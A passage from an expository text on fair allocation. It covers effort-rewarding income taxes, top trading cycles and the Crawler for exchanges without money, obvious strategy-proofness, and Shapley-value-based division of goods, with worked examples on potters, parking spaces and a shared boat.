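| Utilitarian policy | 2 or 0 | 8 or 6 | 3 | 27 |

In each pair, the larger amount goes to people from poor backgrounds. Both policies remove the influence of background. The neutral policy then lets people keep whatever their effort naturally brings them, while the utilitarian policy gives more to people who make more effort, because they turn resources into more welfare. This raises average welfare from 12 to 15. So even people who agree to compensate for bad luck and hold people responsible for effort would want different taxes.

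Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2006) start from the neutral view in their article on income tax. People differ in skill and in how much they like leisure, and the tax has to account for how they respond to it. Their first fairness principle is a weak version of the idea that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement. Their second is that there should be no redistribution when everyone has the same skill. As we saw, using a fixed reference talent violates this second principle.

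Under these principles, the better of two taxes is the one whose highest average rate on any low income is lower. The average rate determines how much the least skilled people keep for an hour's work. If a potter who makes 1 pot an hour faces an average rate of 20%, she keeps 0.80 an hour. A subsidy counts as a negative rate, so at −50% she gets 1.50.

Fleurbaey and Maniquet conclude that the largest subsidies should go to the working poor, meaning people who have the lowest skill and work the longest hours. This is surprising, since someone equally skilled who works half as long has less money. But a flat benefit of 5 is 100% of a part-time worker's income of 5 and only 50% of a full-time worker's income of 10. Counting the benefit as a negative tax, the full-time worker therefore has the higher average tax rate, at −50% rather than −100%. Moving some of the money from part-time to full-time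 workers lowers that higher rate, so the policy does better on the test.

For the potters, a schedule with this feature could pay 1.50 for each of the first ten pots and 0.40 for each pot after that. If they keep their original hours, A gets 23, B gets 15 and C gets 17, which adds up to the 55 they earn. B receives the largest subsidy, 5. She gets 1.50 for an hour's work, while A gets only 1.20 an hour after the first ten pots, despite making three times as many pots an hour.

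The tax therefore leaves part of the reward for effort in place. Of two equally talented people, the one who works longer still gets more, and the tax preserves this reward best for the least talented. But equal effort doesn't always bring equal pay, since A gets 8 more than B for the same ten hours. Equally talented people don't always get equal transfers either, because A pays 7 while C, who is just as talented, receives 2.

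Later work found similar taxes. Fleurbaey and Maniquet (2007), in *Help the Low Skilled or Let the Hardworking Thrive*, show that some fairness principles lead to progressive taxes and others to a tax exemption for incomes below the minimum wage. Henry de Frahan and Maniquet (2021), in *Preference Responsibility versus Poverty Reduction in the Taxation of Labor Incomes*, combine the aim of reducing poverty with the requirement to treat people with the same wage alike, whatever their preferences. They find zero or negative marginal rates on low incomes, so each extra dollar earned adds at least a dollar to what a person can spend. They also find that many people would earn exactly as much as the hardest-working households on the minimum wage. The potters' schedule has a similar effect, because somebody who has made ten pots gets much less for the eleventh.

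Subsidies for the working poor do little for a potter who can't make any pots. She earns nothing, but so does a talented potter who would rather stay at home. The tax office can't tell them apart, so it can't help the first without also paying the second not to work.

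## Rewarding contribution when there is no money

Some exchanges have to work without money, which rules out taxes, bonuses and side payments. Neighbours who swap parking spaces and nurses who swap shifts, for example, often can't add a payment to even things out. Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf described the standard model of such exchanges in 1974. Each agent owns one indivisible object, ranks all the objects without ties, and leaves with exactly one of them. The only possible reward is an object she likes better than her own. She contributes only the object she gives up, so Liu and Zeng measure her contribution by how much the others want it.

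### Top trading cycles

Shapley and Scarf credited David Gale with a method called top trading cycles:

1. Everyone points to the owner of the object she likes best, who may be herself.
2. If we follow the pointing from person to person, we must eventually come back to someone we have already passed, so there is at least one cycle. Everyone in a cycle takes the object she is pointing at and leaves.
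3. The others repeat the procedure with the objects that are left.

Suppose four neighbours own parking spaces 1 to 4, numbered along the street. Neighbours 1 and 2 work near one end and rank the spaces 4, 3, 2, 1. Neighbours 3 and 4 work near the other end and rank them 1, 2, 3, 4. Neighbours 1 and 2 therefore point to neighbour 4, and neighbours 3 and 4 point to neighbour 1. Neighbours 1 and 4 exchange spaces and get their first choices, because they own the spaces in demand. Neighbours 2 and 3 then exchange with each other and get their second choices.

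Ma (1994), in *Strategy-Proofness and the Strict Core in a Market with Indivisibilities*, proved that if people may have any strict ranking of the objects, this rule is the only one that is efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof. Without money there is no sum of valuations to maximise, so efficiency means only that no other allocation would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Individual rationality means that nobody ends up with an object she likes less than her own. Together the three conditions determine how much contribution is rewarded, although none of them is defined in terms of contribution.

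Top trading cycles also satisfies a form of monotonicity. If other people come to rank an agent's object higher and nothing else changes, she never ends up with something worse, according to *Shapley-Scarf Housing Markets* (2021). More people may now point to her, which can only add to her chances to trade. In games with money, we found that rewarding improvement can conflict with choosing from the core, but here the core contains a single allocation and top trading cycles selects it, as *The Crawler* (2019) explains. However, *The core of housing markets from an agent's perspective* (2021) reports that monotonicity fails when the number of people who can trade in one cycle is limited. Kidney exchanges often have such limits.

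### When the truth is best but not obviously best

Top trading cycles rewards the owners of wanted objects only if people report their preferences truthfully. Doing so is always best for them, but they may not realise it. Li (2017) proposed a stricter condition to address this problem in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a deviation first departs from truthful play, the worst possible outcome from telling the truth is at least as good as the best possible outcome from deviating.

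Suppose a bidder values a painting at $10. In an auction where the price rises until only one bidder is left, she should stay in while the price is below $10. If she stays, at worst she gets nothing and pays nothing, which is also the best she can get by quitting. In a sealed-bid Vickrey auction, a bid of $11 might win the painting for $5, while a bid of $10 might lose. To see that $11 is no better, she has to notice that a bid of $10 would also have won at $5. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone who can't reason case by case could still recognise it as dominant.

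Top trading cycles fails the test with three or more agents who may rank the items in any order. Suppose Ada, Bill and Cleo each have a concert ticket and would prefer either of the other two tickets to their own. Ada likes Bill's best and has to make the first real choice. If she tells the truth, Bill and Cleo may want each other's tickets, and Ada keeps her own. If she claims to like Cleo's best, Cleo may want hers in return, and Ada gets her second choice. The best result of lying is therefore better than the worst result of telling the truth. Ada has to work out that lying never helps her, whatever the others want, because if Cleo does want Ada's ticket, she would get Bill's by telling the truth. The same argument applies to whoever chooses first, so no way of running the exchange avoids the problem.

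Li tested the idea with groups of four students, who received money prizes of different sizes. In one version they submitted ranked lists, and a computer gave each student in turn the highest-ranked prize on their list that was still available. In the other they took turns choosing. Ranking sums of money is easy, but 36% of the games with lists ended in the wrong allocation, compared with 7% of those with turns.

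Liu and Zeng cite a 2018 field experiment by Guillen and Hakimov that found a notably high rate of misreporting under top trading cycles. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Implementation of Top Trading Cycles* (Troyan, 2019) identifies exactly when the method can be made obviously strategy-proof. The condition is unlikely to hold in most applications, which Troyan thinks may explain why people rarely use the method.

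### The Crawler

Some objects can be ordered along a line, such as parking spaces on a street or shifts by start time. People often have a favourite point on the line and, of two objects on the same side of it, prefer the nearer one. Economists call these preferences single-peaked. The four neighbours have single-peaked preferences, with their favourites at the two ends of the line.

Ma's theorem no longer holds if we know that everyone's preferences are single-peaked. In 2019 Sophie Bade found another rule, the Crawler, that is also efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof. Under the Crawler, anyone who likes her own object best among those left keeps it and leaves. Neighbours who each prefer the other's object swap, and this repeats until everyone has left.

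Among our four neighbours, 2 and 3 exchange first because 2 wants to move up the street and 3 wants to move down. Neighbour 2 then exchanges with 4 and gets space 4, and neighbour 3 exchanges with 1 and gets space 1. Neighbours 1 and 4 now hold spaces 2 and 3, which they exchange. Neighbours 2 and 3, whose spaces were nobody's favourite, therefore get their first choices, while 1 and 4, who owned the two most wanted spaces, get their second choices. Neighbour 2 started one place nearer to space 4 than neighbour 1 did and stayed nearer. In this case, the Crawler rewards people for starting near what they want rather than for owning what others want.

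The Crawler's advantage is that it can be run so that telling the truth is obviously best. At each stage a person only decides whether to stop or continue along the line, and continuing is safe as long as the next space is better than the one she has.

*Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler* (Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura, 2026) compares the two rules in an experiment with 200 students, who exchanged objects in groups of five for 20 rounds. Some submitted a full ranking at the start, and others made their choices in stages. Only the Crawler in stages is obviously strategy-proof. The last column of the table shows how well off participants were compared with what truthful play would have given them.

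| | Truthful first choice | Truthful throughout | Welfare achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top trading cycles, full ranking | 69.3% | 66.1% | 86.3% |
| Top trading cycles, in stages | 52.3% | 52.3% | 80.5% |
| Crawler, full ranking | 55.1% | 49.4% | 81.0% |
| Crawler, in stages | 94.2% | 62.6% | 93.3% |

The staged Crawler did best on first choices and welfare, but not on truthfulness throughout. Its welfare lead over top trading cycles with full rankings is less certain, because the experimenters ran only two sessions of each version and the difference is no longer statistically significant when they allow for similarities within a session. They also chose only problems in which both rules give the same allocation if everyone is truthful. This made the comparison of behaviour cleaner, but it excluded cases like our four neighbours, where the owners of wanted spaces do worse under the Crawler.

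Misreporting can also take away the reward that top trading cycles gives. In an example from *The lattice structure of the crawler* (Kurashita, 2026), agents 1 and 2 both rank the objects 3, 2, 1, and agent 3 ranks them 2, 1, 3. If everyone is truthful, agents 2 and 3 exchange and both get their favourites. If agent 2 instead claims to like her own object best and agent 3 claims to like agent 1's best, agents 1 and 3 exchange. This is an equilibrium, because nobody can gain by changing only her own report. Agent 3 gets her second choice, although both of the others wanted her object most. Kurashita proves that under the Crawler, everyone likes the truthful result at least as much as the result of any other equilibrium.

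### Four conditions for rewarding owners

Liu and Zeng set out four fairness conditions in the August 2026 version of their paper. They first set aside anyone who likes her own object best among those left, and repeat this until there is no such person. The remaining agents are active. An agent is acclaimed if some other active agent likes her object best among the active ones, and unanimously acclaimed if all the other active agents do. From strongest to weakest, the conditions are:

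- Equity under acclaims: every acclaimed agent gets an active object that she likes at least as much as the object of anyone who acclaims her.
- Equity under bipartite acclaims: if there are exactly two acclaimed agents, both get their favourite active objects.
- Weak equity under bipartite acclaims: if there are exactly two acclaimed agents, at least one of them gets her favourite active object, and a unanimously acclaimed agent always does.
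- Equity under unanimous acclaims: if there are exactly two acclaimed agents and one of them is unanimously acclaimed, she gets her favourite active object.

The strongest condition is based on the idea that someone who likes your object best would gladly trade hers for it, so you shouldn't end up with anything worse than hers. Each condition implies the next. For example, if only two agents are acclaimed, each must like the other's object best, since no active agent likes her own best. Equity under acclaims then entitles each to the other's object, which is her favourite.

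Top trading cycles satisfies all four conditions. Liu and Zeng prove three theorems about how many of them can hold when telling the truth must be obviously the best strategy.

### What obvious incentives cost

Liu and Zeng's first theorem covers exchanges with at least three agents and a rich set of possible preferences. Two objects are connected if they are the top two in one possible ranking and the top two in the opposite order in another. A set of rankings is rich if a chain of connected objects links any two objects, and if the set contains some ranking and its exact reverse. Liu and Zeng show that in these exchanges, an efficient, individually rational and obviously strategy-proof rule can satisfy even the weakest of the four conditions only if all the possible preferences are single-peaked along the same line.

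If preferences are single-peaked, the weakest condition follows from efficiency and strategy-proofness. Suppose the owner of space 4 wants space 1 and everybody else wants space 4. If she didn't get space 1, whoever did would prefer her space, because it is nearer to 4. The two could swap and both gain, so the allocation would not be efficient. The proof needs strategy-proofness only if the spaces extend beyond 1 and 4.

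For other preferences, the proof relies on three agents in much the same position as Ada, Bill and Cleo. Under the weakest fairness condition, the rule must give them what top trading cycles would, and Li's argument then applies.

Both the fairness condition and the richness of the set matter. Suppose agent 1 ranks three objects 3, 2, 1, agent 2 ranks them 1, 2, 3, and agent 3 ranks them 1, 3, 2, which is not single-peaked. The Crawler can still be obviously strategy-proof when such a ranking is allowed, but it gives agent 1 only object 2, even though both other agents like her object best. Liu and Zeng also note that top trading cycles is obviously strategy-proof when everyone has a least favourite point on the line and prefers objects further from it. Such preferences don't form a rich set, because an object in the middle can't be anyone's favourite.

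The second theorem shows that with four or more agents, no efficient, individually rational and obviously strategy-proof rule satisfies equity under bipartite acclaims, even if preferences are single-peaked. Top trading cycles does satisfy it with three agents.

To see the difficulty, suppose neighbour 2 has to make the first real choice, and her true ranking is 3, 4, 2, 1.

- If she tells the truth, neighbour 1 may also want space 3, while neighbours 3 and 4 want space 1. The acclaimed agents are then 1 and 3, who must get each other's spaces. Efficiency gives neighbour 2 space 4.
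- If she claims that space 4 is her favourite, the others may have the rankings in our original example. Neighbours 1 and 4 must then get each other's spaces, and neighbour 2 gets space 3, her true favourite.

The lie can lead to a better outcome than the truth, so the truth isn't obviously best. Liu and Zeng find a similar pair of cases for each of the other three neighbours, so nobody can go first.

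Liu and Zeng's third theorem is that weak equity under bipartite acclaims is possible with single-peaked preferences. They prove it with a new rule, the Designator, which changes how the Crawler fills gaps. We can run the Crawler one person at a time by checking the spaces in order for the first person whose favourite remaining space is her own or a lower-numbered one. She takes it and leaves, and everyone between that space and her old one moves up a place. Under the Designator, her old space goes straight to the owner of the space she originally wanted, if that owner is among the people in between.

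In our example, neighbour 3 takes space 1 and leaves. Under the Crawler, neighbour 1 would move up to space 2 and neighbour 2 to space 3. The Designator instead gives neighbour 3's old space to neighbour 1, because neighbour 3 wanted neighbour 1's space, and neighbour 2 stays put. Neighbour 4 then takes space 2. She had also wanted neighbour 1's space, so neighbour 1 inherits space 4, her favourite. Neighbour 2 gets space 3.

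| | Space is the favourite of | Top trading cycles | Crawler | Designator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour 1 | 3 and 4 | First choice | Second choice | First choice |
| Neighbour 2 | Nobody | Second choice | First choice | Second choice |
| Neighbour 3 | Nobody | Second choice | First choice | First choice |
| Neighbour 4 | 1 and 2 | First choice | Second choice | Second choice |

A person may temporarily inherit a space she likes less than the one she had. But the Designator always leaves her with a space at least as good as every one she held along the way, which helps to make telling the truth obviously her best strategy.

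The Designator improves on the Crawler, but it still rewards contribution rather erratically. Neighbours 1 and 4 are equally in demand, and neighbour 1 gets the better result only because her space has the lower number. Whenever there are two acclaimed agents, the rule favours the one with the lower number, even if more people want the other's object. Suppose neighbours 1, 2 and 3 rank five neighbours' spaces 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, and neighbours 4 and 5 rank them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Three people like neighbour 5's space best, but she gets her second choice. Neighbour 1, whose space two people like best, gets her first choice, and so does neighbour 4, whose space is nobody's favourite.

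### Is being wanted a contribution?

When three heirs shared a boat, Greta counted as the largest contributor because she wanted it most. In an exchange without money, the contributor is the person who has what others want, such as a parking space. This is closer to the everyday meaning of "contributor", since that person gives something up and somebody else benefits. But they may have got the space by luck, so the objection about unearned talent applies to them too.

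Acclaim is also hard to compare with added surplus. Suppose neighbour 1 and her space were not part of the exchange. Under top trading cycles, neighbours 2 and 4 would swap spaces, and neighbour 3 would keep space 3. Neighbour 1's presence therefore moves neighbour 3 from space 3 to space 2 and neighbour 4 from space 2 to space 1, and both prefer their new spaces. But it also moves neighbour 2 from her first choice to her second. We could add up these gains and losses if we had valuations in money, but we can't tell from rankings alone whether the total is positive.

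Acclaim counts only first choices, so it can also exaggerate what someone contributes. If everybody likes space 4 slightly better than space 3, the owner of space 4 gets all the acclaim, although the others would hardly miss her space if they could have space 3. Liu and Zeng recognise a related problem and suggest that an agent whose object is everyone else's second choice may deserve more priority than one whose object is a single person's favourite.

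The two measures do agree about someone who keeps her own object under top trading cycles because she likes it best. She adds nothing to what the others can get from trading, and Liu and Zeng leave her out when they count acclaim.

Acclaim is a reasonable sign that somebody has something to offer, but it doesn't measure how much. It supports the modest claim that the owner of a widely wanted object shouldn't do badly in the exchange better than it supports any ranking of the owners.

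### Shapley shares without payments

If people divide goods that can be split, and we can measure what each person would produce with them, we can return to added surplus even without money. Bei and colleagues define a group's worth as the most its members could produce with all the goods, and treat each agent's Shapley value in this game, φᵢ, as what she is entitled to. An allocation that gives agent i the bundle xᵢ is α-approximately fair if

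vᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ φᵢ/α for every agent i.

An α of 1 would give everyone her full entitlement, and an α of 2 gives everyone at least half.

In general we can't reach 1. The Shapley values add up to the highest total the group can produce, so everyone can get her Shapley value only if the goods go to the people who produce the most with them. In the boat example, Greta would have the boat all year, and Hugo and Iris would get nothing unless she paid them.

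Suppose the three heirs can't pay each other but can divide the year, and that value is proportional to time. Greta, Hugo and Iris value a full year with the boat at 10, 6 and 2, and their Shapley values are 20/3, 8/3 and 2/3. To get these amounts, Greta would need the boat for 2/3 of the year, Hugo for 4/9 and Iris for 1/3, which adds up to 13/9 of a year. If we shrink all three periods in the same proportion to fit into one year, each heir gets 9/13 of their Shapley value, or about 69%.

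| | Greta | Hugo | Iris | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 6.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 10 |
| Part of the year needed for it | 67% | 44% | 33% | 144% |
| Part of the year received | 46% | 31% | 23% | 100% |
| Value received | 4.62 | 1.85 | 0.46 | 6.92 |

Rewarding Hugo and Iris with time instead of money lowers the group's total by 3.08, because they benefit less from the boat than Greta would. Dividing the year equally would lower the total even further, to 6.

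Bei and colleagues give a larger example, in which five research proposals compete for $200,000 and none can use more than $100,000. Each $1,000 produces 10, 3.1, 3, 2 or 1 units of value, depending on the proposal. The total is highest, at 1,310 units, when the funder gives $100,000 to each of the first two proposals and nothing to the others, even though the third is almost as productive as the second. The fairest division by their measure gives the five proposals $61,900, $38,900, $37,800, $32,500 and $28,900. Each gets about 72% of its Shapley value, and the total is 947 units, compared with 764 under an equal split.

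They also prove that if each extra unit of a good never adds more value than the one before, there is always an allocation among n agents with α no higher than ln n + 1. With 100 agents, this guarantees each of them at least 17.8% of her Shapley value.

1. Let the agents arrive in random order. When someone arrives, note what she would get if the people present divided the goods so as to produce the most. Her marginal contribution is never more than the value of this bundle.
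2. Each of the first j people is equally likely to be the last of them to arrive, so on average the jth arrival's bundle contains 1/j of each good.
3. If we promise every agent her average bundle, we therefore promise 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n of each good, which is at most ln n + 1.
4. We shrink the promises until they fit. Since extra units never add more than earlier ones, nobody's value falls by more than the same factor.

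No allocation rule can do much better in general, even if it uses lotteries. Suppose each person is many times as productive as the next. If the i-th most productive person arrives before everyone more productive, which happens with probability 1/i, she adds nearly everything she could produce. Otherwise she adds nothing. She therefore needs nearly 1/i of the good to get her Shapley value, and these shares again add up to about 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

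Such extreme differences are rare, and Bei and colleagues show that the guarantee is better without them:

| Situation | Highest α needed |
|---|---|
| Any number of goods, n agents | ln n + 1 |
| Agents can use at most D times the supply of any good in total | ln D + 2 |
| Value proportional to quantity, k types of agent | k |
| Value proportional to quantity, and nobody gets more than γ times as much value from a good as anyone else | ln γ + 1 |

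For example, if the best researcher produces at most twice as much per dollar as the worst, everyone can get at least 59% of her Shapley value, however many applicants there are. The total is then at least 59% of the highest possible total, because the Shapley values add up to that maximum.

All of this assumes the funder knows how productive everyone is. If the heirs had to report their own valuations, Hugo could claim the boat was worth 9 to him instead of 6 and get it for 35% of the year instead of 31%.
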